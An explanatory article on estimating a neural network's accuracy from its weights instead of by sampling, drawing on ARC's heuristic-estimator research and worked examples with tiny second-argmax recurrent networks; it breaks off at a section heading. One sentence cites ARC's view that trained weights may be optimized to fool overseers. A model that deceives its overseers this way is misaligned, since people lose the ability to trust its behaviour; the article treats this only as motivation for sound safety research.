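# Estimating a neural network's accuracy from its weights, without sampling

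## Accuracy as a probability, and two ways to estimate it

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a fixed set of stored numbers, its weights, and puts out another list. Training is the process that sets the weights. When the job is to choose among several possible answers, the network puts out one score for each of them, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit counts as its choice. The accuracy of the network is the probability that this choice is correct on an input drawn at random from some stated distribution:

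accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y],

where x is the random input, M(x) the network's choice and y the correct answer for x.

Most networks in practical use take inputs whose distribution nobody can write down, such as the photographs people take or the questions they type, so engineers measure accuracy on a collection of examples and hope the collection is typical. But when a formula or short program generates the inputs and another determines the correct answers, the weights determine the network's accuracy exactly, just as the make-up of a deck of cards determines the odds of a flush. The accuracy can then be calculated, though most people instead estimate it by running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right.

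One example is a family of very small networks from *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, California. Each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest. For the list 0.3, −1.2, 0.9, the correct answer is the first position. The numbers are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After reading each number, the network combines it with what it has kept from the earlier ones and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU, each logit would be a single weighted sum of the inputs. ReLU makes the network's arithmetic depend on the input, and the number of cases can grow very fast. Two of these networks will come up again.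 One handles lists of two numbers, has 10 weights, and errs about once in 13,000 lists. The other handles lists of ten, has 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time.

The expectation of a random quantity X, written E[X], is the average of all the values it can take, each weighted by its probability. Accuracy is an expectation because, if each input scores 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is Pr[M(x) = y]. The strongest results so far concern a different quantity, the expected value of a network's raw output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks whose weights are still random. The accuracy of a trained network is harder to estimate. In January 2026, ARC wrote that merely matching sampling on the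 432-weight network would count as a major breakthrough.

### The sampling estimate and its error

Draw N inputs independently from the distribution, run the network on each, and report the fraction it gets right. This is the sampling estimate, also known as a Monte Carlo estimate, and its typical error follows from a short calculation. Write p for the true accuracy. A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the score has mean p and variance p − p², which is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N. The standard error is the square root of the result,

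√(p(1 − p)/N),

and about 95% of the time a large sample gives an estimate within two standard errors of the truth.

For the 432-weight network, p is 0.953, so with 10,000 samples the formula gives an error of √(0.953 × 0.047/10,000) ≈ 0.0021, or about 0.2 percentage points. That is good enough for most purposes and takes little compute. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs. The number of weights and the length of the list don't appear in the formula, so a bigger network needs more compute per run but not more runs. This is a large part of why sampling is so hard to beat.

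Sampling does much worse on the ten-weight network. Ten thousand runs of that network produce 0.77 errors on average, and there is a 46% chance that they produce none, in which case the sampling estimate of its accuracy is 100%. To estimate the error rate q = 1/13,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value, we need √(q(1 − q)/N) = q/10, which gives N = 100(1 − q)/q, or about 1.3 million samples. Counting errors leads to the same answer, since 1.3 million runs contain about 100 errors, and a count of rare events fluctuates by roughly its square root, here 10, or 10%. An error a thousand times rarer would need a thousand times as many runs to reach the same relative precision.

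Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, wants to calculate accuracy from the weights partly because the calculation could cover errors too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Another reason is that it could supply a usable gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights to raise accuracy. The fraction correct in a fixed sample doesn't supply one, because it stays flat under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps. The calculation would also give some explanation of why the network succeeds, which a sample does not.

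### Induction and deduction

Wu's thesis, which grew out of a stay at ARC, sorts estimates by the kind of reasoning behind them. An inductive estimate takes a property observed in a few cases and extends it to the rest. Sampling is an example: if the network was right on 95% of the sampled inputs, it is presumably right on about 95% of all inputs. A deductive estimate starts from the network's weights and how they connect, and works out what follows. Unlike a proof, in which every step is certain, a deductive estimate may contain steps that are only plausible, and it can be badly wrong. For example, before any analysis, one might say that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. ARC counts this as a very crude deductive estimate, and for the 432-weight network it is off by 85 percentage points.

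Wu explains the difference between deduction and sampling with a chain of causes. A network's definition gives rise to facts about its structure, which give rise to its outputs. Deduction follows the chain from the definition to the outputs. When we sample, we start from the outputs, and if they are lopsided, we infer that there must be some structural cause, without identifying it, and predict that unseen outputs will be lopsided too.

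A Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that takes in n bits and returns 0 or 1, brings out how far apart the two can be. The task is to estimate the circuit's average output over all 2ⁿ inputs. Someone evaluates it on 100 of them, and every time the output is 1. The sampling estimate is 1. A deductive estimator with no other information begins with a guess of ½ for each input, replaces the guess on the 100 inputs whose outputs it now has, and leaves all the others alone. Its estimate is

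(½ · (2ⁿ − 100) + 100)/2ⁿ = ½ + 50/2ⁿ.

With 20 input bits, that comes to 0.50005. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses the same example with a starting guess of 0, which makes the deductive estimate 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits.

An estimator that may not extrapolate from outputs will generally get a surprising answer right only if it has worked through the structure that produces it. The restriction still looks perverse, because it rules out strong evidence. If the outputs were coin tosses, a run of a hundred 1s would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰, and any sensible person would bet heavily that the next output is another 1. Wu concedes that inductive arguments are often the more convincing kind, especially when they come with a guarantee on the size of the error. ARC believes, though nobody has proved, that if a circuit always returns 1, some short explanation of that fact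 exists. On this view, the estimator should return 1 once it has the explanation and not before.

A deductive estimate can still involve running the circuit on particular inputs. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, where a naive analysis gives 0.5. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference, since the standard error is then 0.005. If an argument shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can compute the average exactly by evaluating all 1,024 settings of those bits. It applies each result only to inputs that the argument has already shown to give the same output.

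An estimation method can be deterministic and still be inductive rather than deductive, as an example from Wu shows. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short string of bits, the seed, into a long string that no fast program can tell from a random one. Computer scientists widely believe that good generators exist with seeds so short that one can try them all. Suppose we run the sampling estimate with each of the generator's strings in place of random numbers and average the results. This procedure gives the same answer every time, but it is still inductive, because it treats the inputs it has tried as representative of the ones it has not.

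The converse also holds. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an essay by one of ARC's researchers, gives an example. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. The sampling estimate adds up the scores of m numbers picked at random and divides by m. A deductive estimate can start from the presumption that the scores average zero and that one score carries no information about another. It adds up the same m scores but divides by 2³⁰, and this divisor is the only difference between the two procedures. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is around 0.00003 in size. With a thousand numbers checked, the sampling estimate will typically be off by 0.03 and the deductive one by about 0.00003. If the presumption were false, the deductive estimate would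 stay near zero however lopsided the thousand scores were.

ARC uses the word "mechanistic" for "deductive", and acknowledges in the same essay that it has no clear definition of the term. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour that has been examined. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they do so in general.

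### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made deductive guesses about quantities they cannot compute. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a step that many of these guesses share. When mathematicians don't know how X and Y are related, they estimate the expectation of the product XY as E[X] · E[Y]. Similarly, they estimate the probability that two events both happen by multiplying the events' probabilities. They revise the estimate if someone points out a reason for a correlation.

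The main example is estimating how many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, there are below N. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate. If we presume that the two events are independent, it is about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs, or 5,239 for N = 1,000,000.

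The next step is to correct this estimate. If x is a prime greater than 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance, because when 3 does not divide x, it divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time. Making this kind of correction for every prime raises the estimate by about 32%, to 6,917. Smaller numbers are also more likely to be prime than larger ones, and allowing for that brings the estimate to about 8,250, without examining any twin primes. The actual count is 8,169.

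The twin prime conjecture holds that the pairs never run out. The heuristic argument supports this, since N/(ln N)² grows without limit, but does not prove it. The nearest proved statement, reported in September in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, a bound lowered from 246 with the help of AI. A proof of the conjecture itself remains far off. Proving it is harder than making an estimate because a proof has to exclude every correlation that might exist, not just account for those someone has noticed.

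That is also the weakness of the estimate. If the first step is applied to pairs x and x + 1, it again predicts N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many in total. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues distinguish between the scatter expected by chance and the error from a relationship that nobody has yet pointed out, a distinction that matters for every method built on the presumption. The argument's probabilities measured only the scatter, so it gave probability 1 to a false conclusion.

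The number of valid Sudoku grids, an example Wu uses, shows how much error one missed relationship can cause. A valid grid has each digit once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. There are (9!)⁹ ways to fill the nine boxes correctly. Treating the nine row conditions and nine column conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 valid grids, but the true number is about 6.7 × 10²¹. Most of the error arises because three correctly filled boxes side by side contain each digit three times in total, so if two of their rows are correct, the third must be too. The estimate still multiplies in a separate probability for the third row. The exact chance that all three rows are correct is 1 in 50,400, but multiplying their separate chances gives about 1 in 44 million. Using the exact figure for each of the three bands of rows and three stacks of columns, while still treating bands and stacks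 as independent, raises the estimate to 6.66 × 10²¹, within 0.3% of the true number.

### The estimator nobody has built

In both examples, a person decided which correlations were worth noticing. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a program could do the rest. Their proposed program, a heuristic estimator, is an efficient procedure that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity. The idea is modeled on the proof verifier, a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement works. Unlike a verifier, which can't establish a statement without a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in. It does not have to find the arguments itself. For a neural network, the quantity would be its accuracy, and the arguments would describe structure in its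 weights.

Specifying what such a program should do has turned out to be difficult. The 2022 paper lists six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Estimates should be consistent with anything proved, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them. When no argument links two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. Simple candidates fail, such as the rule that returns the midpoint of whatever bounds have been proved. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, this rule estimates each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as ½, so the estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimate of their sum should be 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator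 with all six properties.

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to add a seventh: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of the idea requires that, over some distribution of problems, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the simpler estimates that went into the final one. They call this "accuracy", but it is unrelated to the accuracy of a network. They tried it on two problems and gave it up. In the first, which concerned products of correlated Gaussian variables, finding the right weighted combination of two simple estimates proved at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The second was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is computed by taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying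 the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. If no entry is negative, the permanent cannot be negative either, but the estimator that met the criterion sometimes gave negative answers for such matrices. A more natural formula never did, but it failed the criterion. They also saw no principled way to choose the distribution of problems, which they considered perhaps the greatest limitation. The paper leaves the search for a reasonable estimator open.

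One objection to the whole idea, which Christiano and colleagues raise themselves, is that someone can select true arguments in order to mislead. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate starts at 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, which is further from the correct total of 78, though proofs for all twenty digits would bring it to 78. If someone presents proofs only for the nine digits that are 5 or more, those nine add up to 60, the other eleven still count as 4.5 each, and the estimate rises to 109.5. Every argument is valid, but the result is much worse than the starting guess. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing each argument for the computations it contains, which would favour short explanations over long selective lists.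 They grant that this penalty would help in the search for good arguments but would not stop bad ones from distorting the estimate.

Wu treats the universal estimator as an aspiration and builds narrower ones, each for a particular kind of network and a particular quantity. Each estimator's algorithm specifies which correlations to track, so there is no separate set of arguments to select. ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable arguments and the same amount of compute. Its researchers also pursue this conjecture one type of network at a time.

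## Specifying the inputs, the correct answers and the network

Calculating a network's accuracy first requires specifying the distribution of the inputs, a rule for the correct answer, the exact weights, and a rule for ties.

The distribution is necessary because the weights alone do not determine the accuracy. For example, a network that always answers "first" finds the second largest of two independent random numbers half the time, but it is always right if the lists are in ascending order. The distribution also has to be a formula or a program. With only a file of examples, we can count successes on those examples but have no basis for calculating the accuracy on other inputs. Without a rule for the correct answer, we could calculate how often the network gives each answer but not how often it is right.

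The weights have to be exact because small differences can matter a great deal. In the ten-weight network, ARC traced the errors to two quantities, computed from the weights, that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. Rounding the weights to three significant figures could easily change these quantities by more than that and give a completely different error rate.

Related fields need similar specifications. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), correctness in the strict mathematical sense requires a formal specification, for example that the network computes the maximum of its inputs, or sorts them. A proof of such a property covers every input, so it needs no input distribution. *BaB-prob* (2025), a method for proving that a network behaves acceptably with at least a given probability, needs both an input distribution and a set of acceptable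 outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also assume a formally specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output. Estimating accuracy requires slightly more specification, because the acceptable output depends on the input.

### The second-argmax networks

The second-argmax task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list; the position of the largest is called the argmax. The numbers, x(0), x(1), …, x(n − 1), are again independent standard Gaussian draws. Wu chose the task as one of the simplest that is not trivial for a small recurrent network, before having any idea what the estimator would look like. Finding the largest number would have been too easy, because the numbers themselves can serve as the logits.

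A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. What it keeps from the earlier numbers is a list of d values, the hidden state h, which starts at zero. Each new number updates the state,

h(t + 1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t)),

and the final state determines the logits,

logits = W_oh h(n).

W_hi is a column of d weights that feeds the new number to the d neurons. W_hh, a d × d matrix, carries the old state into the new one, and W_oh, an n × d matrix, turns the last state into n logits. That makes d + d² + nd weights in all. The three networks that ARC analyses in most detail have these sizes:

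| Hidden size d | List length n | W_hi | W_hh | W_oh | Total weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

ARC also built a version of the smallest network by hand, with every weight +1 or −1. Its input weights are (1, −1), the rows of W_hh are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of W_oh are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the list 0.5, −0.3, the first number produces 0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the state (0.5, 0). At the next step the first neuron receives −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 and the second 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the state becomes (0, 0.8) and the logits are −0.8 and 0.8. The network outputs the second position, which is correct. For any list of two, the logits are x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1), so this network is always right. The trained network, once its neurons are rescaled,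 has the same pattern of signs, but its weights do not balance perfectly.

ARC trained the networks to minimize cross-entropy rather than to maximize accuracy directly. Cross-entropy is a closely related loss that penalizes a network for assigning low probability to the correct answer.

Logits in these networks can tie with positive probability, because they are all zero if ReLU sets every neuron to zero at the last step. Consider a network with a single neuron that reads two numbers, with W_hi = 1, W_hh = 0 and output weights 1 and −1. Its final state is ReLU(x(1)), which is zero for half of all lists. The network chooses the first position when x(1) is positive, and it does so correctly on 3/8 of all lists. On the other half the logits tie, and the correct answer is the first position on 1/8 of all lists and the second on 3/8. The accuracy is therefore 37.5% if ties count as errors, 50%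 if the earlier position wins and 75% if the later one does. Wu splits the credit, as if vanishingly small random noise broke the tie, which gives an accuracy of 62.5%.

Two numbers in the list could also tie, but this has probability zero for Gaussian draws. If the numbers were dice rolls, the rule for the correct answer would have to specify whether the second largest of 5, 5 and 3 is 5 or 3.

### Only the direction of the input matters

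Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's sum. These networks have no biases, which simplifies the problem. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z), so multiplying the whole list by a also multiplies h(1), h(2) and every later layer by a, including the logits. The highest logit stays the highest and the second-largest number stays in the same position, so a network that is right on 0.3, −1.2, 0.9 is also right on 30, −120, 90. This would fail with biases, because a constant affects small inputs more than large ones.

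The list can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, where only its direction from the origin affects whether the network is right. Under the standard Gaussian all directions are equally likely, so the accuracy is the fraction of a sphere's surface on which the network answers correctly. For lists of two numbers the sphere is a circle, and the ten-weight network is wrong on about 0.028 of its 360 degrees. Any other distribution in which all directions are equally likely gives the same accuracy. Independent draws from the interval between −1 and 1 may give a different accuracy, because they fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners.

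### The correct answer as a set of inequalities

The number x(i) is the second largest when some x(j) exceeds it and it exceeds all the others:

x(j) > x(i) > x(k) for every other k.

For a given i and j, these are n − 1 linear inequalities. Each one, such as x(j) − x(i) > 0, holds on one side of a flat boundary through the origin (a half-space). The points that satisfy all of them form a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin. There is one cone for each choice of largest and second largest, so there are n(n − 1) in total. Lists of ten have 90 cones, and by symmetry each contains 1/90 of the probability.

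The network's choice has the same form. A linear region is a set of lists on which the same neurons are active. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so logit i is the highest when n − 1 more linear inequalities hold, whose boundaries also pass through the origin. The lists that the network gets right therefore form a set of cones, and its accuracy is the total probability they contain. However, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

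Wu describes the algorithms that exploit this as "somewhat bespoke", and it is easy to find tasks they would not suit. One is deciding whether the product of n numbers is positive. The answer depends only on their signs, so this task also divides the space into cones, but there are 2ⁿ of them. For 40 numbers, that is about 1.1 trillion, compared with 1,560 for second-argmax. Deciding whether the sum of the squares exceeds n poses a different problem, because the boundary is curved and the length of the input vector matters.

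Estimating the average output of a random network requires only an input distribution and a set of weights, not correct answers or a rule for ties. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, its method extends easily to a loss that depends only on the output, by treating the loss as one more activation function. A loss that also depends on the input, as accuracy does, may take more work.

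### Which tasks can be specified

The same paper lists board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where we can specify both the inputs and the loss. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won. Once we fix the weights of two chess-playing networks and how each picks its moves, the win rate of one against the other is a definite number. In formal mathematics, a proof checker determines which answers are correct, but someone still has to define a distribution of problems.

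Defining such a number is far easier than calculating it. If ARC's conjecture that deduction can match sampling is right, one could estimate the chess win rate well without playing any games, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each side's strategy. The paper calls the conjecture bold, and nobody has done anything like this for chess.

We cannot specify photographs of cats in this way, because we have no formula for the pictures and no formal rule for which arrangements of pixels show a Siamese. The same is true of predicting the next word of a text from the internet.

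### Replacing the data with a generator

Wu suggests a substitute. A generative model is a network that turns random noise into realistic examples. Suppose that one such model, G, takes in a list z of standard Gaussian numbers and puts out both a picture, G_x(z), and a label for the breed of cat, G_y(z). For a classifier M, the quantity

Pr[M(G_x(z)) = G_y(z)]

is as well defined as accuracy on the second-argmax task. The noise has a known distribution, and the weights of G take the place of the missing formula. Wu has not tried this out. An estimator would have to work its way through G before it even reached M, and G is itself a large trained network, the kind that deductive methods handle worst.

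Even a perfect calculation would give the accuracy on the generator's pictures rather than on real ones. These accuracies differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. If that distance is 0.02, the accuracies differ by at most two percentage points. An error of that size might be acceptable for a classifier that is right 95% of the time, but it is too large for checking whether a classifier errs once in 13,000 pictures. Wrong labels also cause error. If G mislabels 3% of its pictures, a classifier that always recognises the true breed scores 97%.

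Nobody can calculate the distance, because that would require the missing formula for real photographs, so in practice people look at samples. *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes a way to generate test images that meet written requirements, such as particular features of a road scene. The researchers had no precise specification to check the images against, so they judged random samples by eye. A deductive estimate of M's accuracy on generated pictures would therefore still depend on an inductive judgement about those pictures.

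*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models in a similar role, to represent real-world changes in the input when proving that a classifier is robust. It acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. A proof may fail because the generator had too little training in some region, rather than because of a fault in the classifier.

The substitute works best where making a problem together with its answer is easier than solving it. Wu's example is the planted clique. A program generates a random graph, which is a set of points with some pairs joined by lines, then chooses a group of points and joins every pair within it. The program can record this group as the correct answer, but finding the group from the graph alone is much harder. Here the program defines the task, so its distribution can't differ from a real one.

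### Letting a second model decide what is correct

A network can also replace the rule for correct answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a self-driving car that must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of its camera. One trains a second network to recognise stop signs, instead of defining all their possible positions, shapes and colours in logic. Whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network must command the car to slow down. The paper warns that the two networks should learn from different datasets. Otherwise both may miss the same signs, say those covered in snow, and the car could drive past every such sign without violating the formal requirement.

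Wu extends the idea to language models. One can make "the model writes buggy code" precise enough to calculate with by defining it as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". The definition must include GPT-4's weights and the way it picks its words. The probability of this event is the chance that GPT-4 reports a bug, which matches the chance of a bug only to the extent that GPT-4 is a good judge.

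We can make almost any question about a model formal by using one network to supply the inputs and another to judge the outputs. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher, one commenter objected that a formal input distribution "just passes the buck" to the generator, which learned from real data and whose behaviour must at some point be explained too. The objection seems right to me if the goal is explanation, but we can define the model's accuracy without explaining the generator. The accuracy on generated pictures is a fixed number even if no one can explain why the pictures look like cats.

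### Distributions known only through data

The remaining option is to learn the input distribution from examples and analyse only the network deductively. ARC thinks this requires some prior assumption about the distribution, and gives a simple case. Suppose the input is a single number from a Gaussian with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean, and we have T examples. Sampling runs the network on each example and averages the outputs. The alternative is to estimate the mean from the examples, then calculate the network's average output over the Gaussian with that mean. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with either method, but the second has a smaller constant.

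The size of the advantage depends on which probability we want to estimate. If the standard deviation is 1 and the true mean is 0, the first method needs about 1.6 times as many examples as the second to estimate the probability that the input is positive with the same error. For the probability that the input exceeds 3, it needs about 69 times as many, because only one example in 740 exceeds 3, while the second method uses every example to estimate the mean. The whole advantage comes from assuming that the distribution is Gaussian. If large values are more common than a Gaussian predicts, the second method will converge to a wrong answer.

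ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the data, but not about the network. Reasoning about the weights cannot reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so this has to be learned from examples. ARC defends the distinction by arguing that training has optimized the weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimized the data in that way.

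Matolcsi doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so any account of the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. Matolcsi asks what would then prevent someone from declaring "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" a brute fact too. An ARC researcher answered in 2026 that the method should prefer simple facts, and that "Obama" after "Barack" is simple, while a statement about everything a model does is about as complicated as the model. The researcher added that ARC no longer allows brute facts about purely computational systems such as chess, only about data from an unknown distribution.

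The approach described in that reply is still a plan. ARC has spent very little time on real data, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists handling input distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

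## Computing accuracy exactly, region by region

ReLU keeps the sums of active neurons and replaces the others with zero. Once we fix which neurons are active at each step, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights, so every logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Which neurons are active depends on the list, so the exact method goes through every possible combination of active neurons, works out which lists produce it, and adds up the probability of the lists on which the network is right.

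A recurrent network with d neurons that reads n numbers applies ReLU nd times. Each application has two possible outcomes, so there are at most 2ⁿᵈ combinations, called activation patterns. Each pattern that can occur has its own linear region. Wu proves that this region is an intersection of nd half-spaces and that a computer can find their boundaries quickly.

### Finding the boundaries of a region

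The procedure follows the network step by step. Choose a pattern, and suppose that on its region the hidden state after t numbers is h(t) = Ax, where x is the whole list and A is a d × n matrix. At the start the state is zero, so A is all zeros. Before ReLU, the sum that reaches neuron j at the next step is a · x, with

a = (row j of W_hh) A + (entry j of W_hi) e(t),

where e(t) is a list with a 1 in the position of the number being read and zeros elsewhere. If the pattern has neuron j active at this step, the list must satisfy a · x > 0, and a becomes row j of the new A. If the pattern has it inactive, the list must satisfy a · x ≤ 0, and row j becomes zeros. After n steps we have nd inequalities, and the matrix W_oh A gives the logits. The whole calculation takes on the order of n²d² operations for each pattern.

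ARC built a two-neuron network by hand, with input weights (1, −1), recurrent rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and output rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In one of its activation patterns, only the first neuron is active at the first step and only the second at the next. At the first step the neurons receive x(0) and −x(0), so x(0) must be positive, and the state is (x(0), 0). At the next step they receive x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1), so x(1) must be less than x(0). The final state is (0, x(0) − x(1)), and the logits are x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1). The region for this pattern is a 135-degree wedge, which contains 3/8 of all lists.

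Only four of the 16 patterns occur with positive probability. For instance, both neurons can't be active at the first step, because x(0) and −x(0) can't both be positive. The logits have the same formulas in all four patterns, because ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) = −z for every z. After the first number, the second neuron minus the first is therefore −x(0), so the next sums are x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1). Applying the identity again at the output gives logits of x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1). The first logit is higher exactly when x(1) > x(0), which is when the first number is the second largest, so the accuracy is 100%.

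Whether this network has four linear regions or one depends on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. Some count sets of active neurons, which gives four here. Others depend only on the function the network computes, which gives one because that function is the same weighted sum everywhere. The exact method uses sets of active neurons because they can be computed directly from the weights.

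### The ten-weight network

Changing one weight in the hand-built network, the first −1 in W_hh, to −½ causes errors by moving the boundary between its two answers. If x(0) is positive, the neurons then receive x(1) − ½x(0) and x(0) − x(1) at the last step, so both are active when x(1) lies between ½x(0) and x(0). In that region the second logit exceeds the first by 3x(0) − 4x(1), so the network switches answers at x(1) = ¾x(0) instead of x(1) = x(0). For the list 1, 0.9 the logits are 0.3 and −0.3, so it picks the first position, although 0.9 is the second largest. The lines x(1) = ¾x(0) and x(1) = x(0) lie at 36.87 and 45 degrees. The network is wrong on the 8.13 degrees between them, or 2.3% of all lists, and right everywhere else.

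The trained network has errors of the same kind, only much smaller. ARC first rescales its neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1. This doesn't change the network's answers, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number is offset by dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The rows of W_hh then have the form (−α, β) and (γ, −δ), with α and δ between 0 and 1 and β and γ at least 1. The second logit minus the first is D = v · (second neuron) − u · (first neuron), where u and v are positive. The network outputs the second position when D is positive and the first when it is negative.

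Following the network through its two steps gives six regions:

| First number | Second number | Active at the last step | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(0) > 0 | x(1) > γx(0) | first neuron | −u(x(1) − αx(0)) |
| x(0) > 0 | αx(0) < x(1) < γx(0) | both | (uα + vγ)x(0) − (u + v)x(1) |
| x(0) > 0 | x(1) < αx(0) | second neuron | v(γx(0) − x(1)) |
| x(0) < 0 | x(1) > δx(0) | first neuron | −u(x(1) − βx(0)) |
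| x(0) < 0 | βx(0) < x(1) < δx(0) | both | (uβ + vδ)x(0) − (u + v)x(1) |
| x(0) < 0 | x(1) < βx(0) | second neuron | v(δx(0) − x(1)) |

Wherever only one neuron is active at the last step, D has the right sign. In the top row, for example, x(1) > γx(0) ≥ x(0) ≥ αx(0). So D is negative and the network picks the first position, which is correct because x(1) > x(0).

All the errors therefore lie in the two regions where both neurons are active, the same two that the line x(0) = x(1) crosses. In these regions, the network's answer changes along the line x(1) = rx(0), where r is (uα + vγ)/(u + v) for positive x(0) and (uβ + vδ)/(u + v) for negative x(0). If r were exactly 1 in both regions, there would be no errors. Training brought both values of r to within about 2⁻¹¹ (1/2,048) of 1.

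A line with slope r makes an angle of arctan r with the horizontal axis, and the line x(0) = x(1) makes an angle of π/4. Near r = 1, arctan r changes half as fast as r, so a difference of 1/2¹¹ in the slope gives an angle of about 1/2¹² radians. The two regions contribute one such wedge each, and together they take up 1/2¹¹ of the 2π radians in a full circle. The error rate is

(1/2¹¹)/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/12,868,

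which agrees closely with the rate ARC measured by running the network. Using the actual ratios and the arctangents themselves gives the error rate to within the computer's rounding error. That takes a few dozen operations, whereas sampling needs about 1.3 million runs to get within 10% of it.

ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, by a measure called surprise accounting. ARC still calls the method "brute force" because it amounts to checking the regions one by one.

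### Accuracy as a sum of cone probabilities

The same calculation works for any second-argmax network. The lists that the network gets right form a set of cones, and Wu adds up their probabilities:

accuracy = Σ Pr[x has pattern S, and x(j) > x(i) > every other x(k), and logit i is the highest],

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿᵈ patterns S and all n(n − 1) choices of i and j. No list is counted twice, because each has only one pattern and, apart from ties, one largest and one second-largest number. If every neuron is inactive at the last step, the rule for ties determines how much of that probability to include.

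Each term is the probability of one cone, which is the intersection of nd half-spaces from the pattern, n − 1 from the order of the numbers, and n − 1 from the logits. For three numbers and three neurons, there are 2⁹ × 6 = 3,072 terms, each with 13 half-spaces.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) gives a version of the formula for ordinary layered ReLU networks with biases. Once the pattern is fixed, the sum reaching each neuron is a linear function of the inputs, so if the inputs are Gaussian, the sums are jointly Gaussian. The probability of the region is the probability that every sum has the sign the pattern requires, a well-studied quantity called an orthant probability. The inputs can also follow a mixture of Gaussians, which can approximate almost any distribution. In that case, the region's probability is the weighted sum of the orthant probabilities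 for each component.

### Three inputs and Girard's theorem

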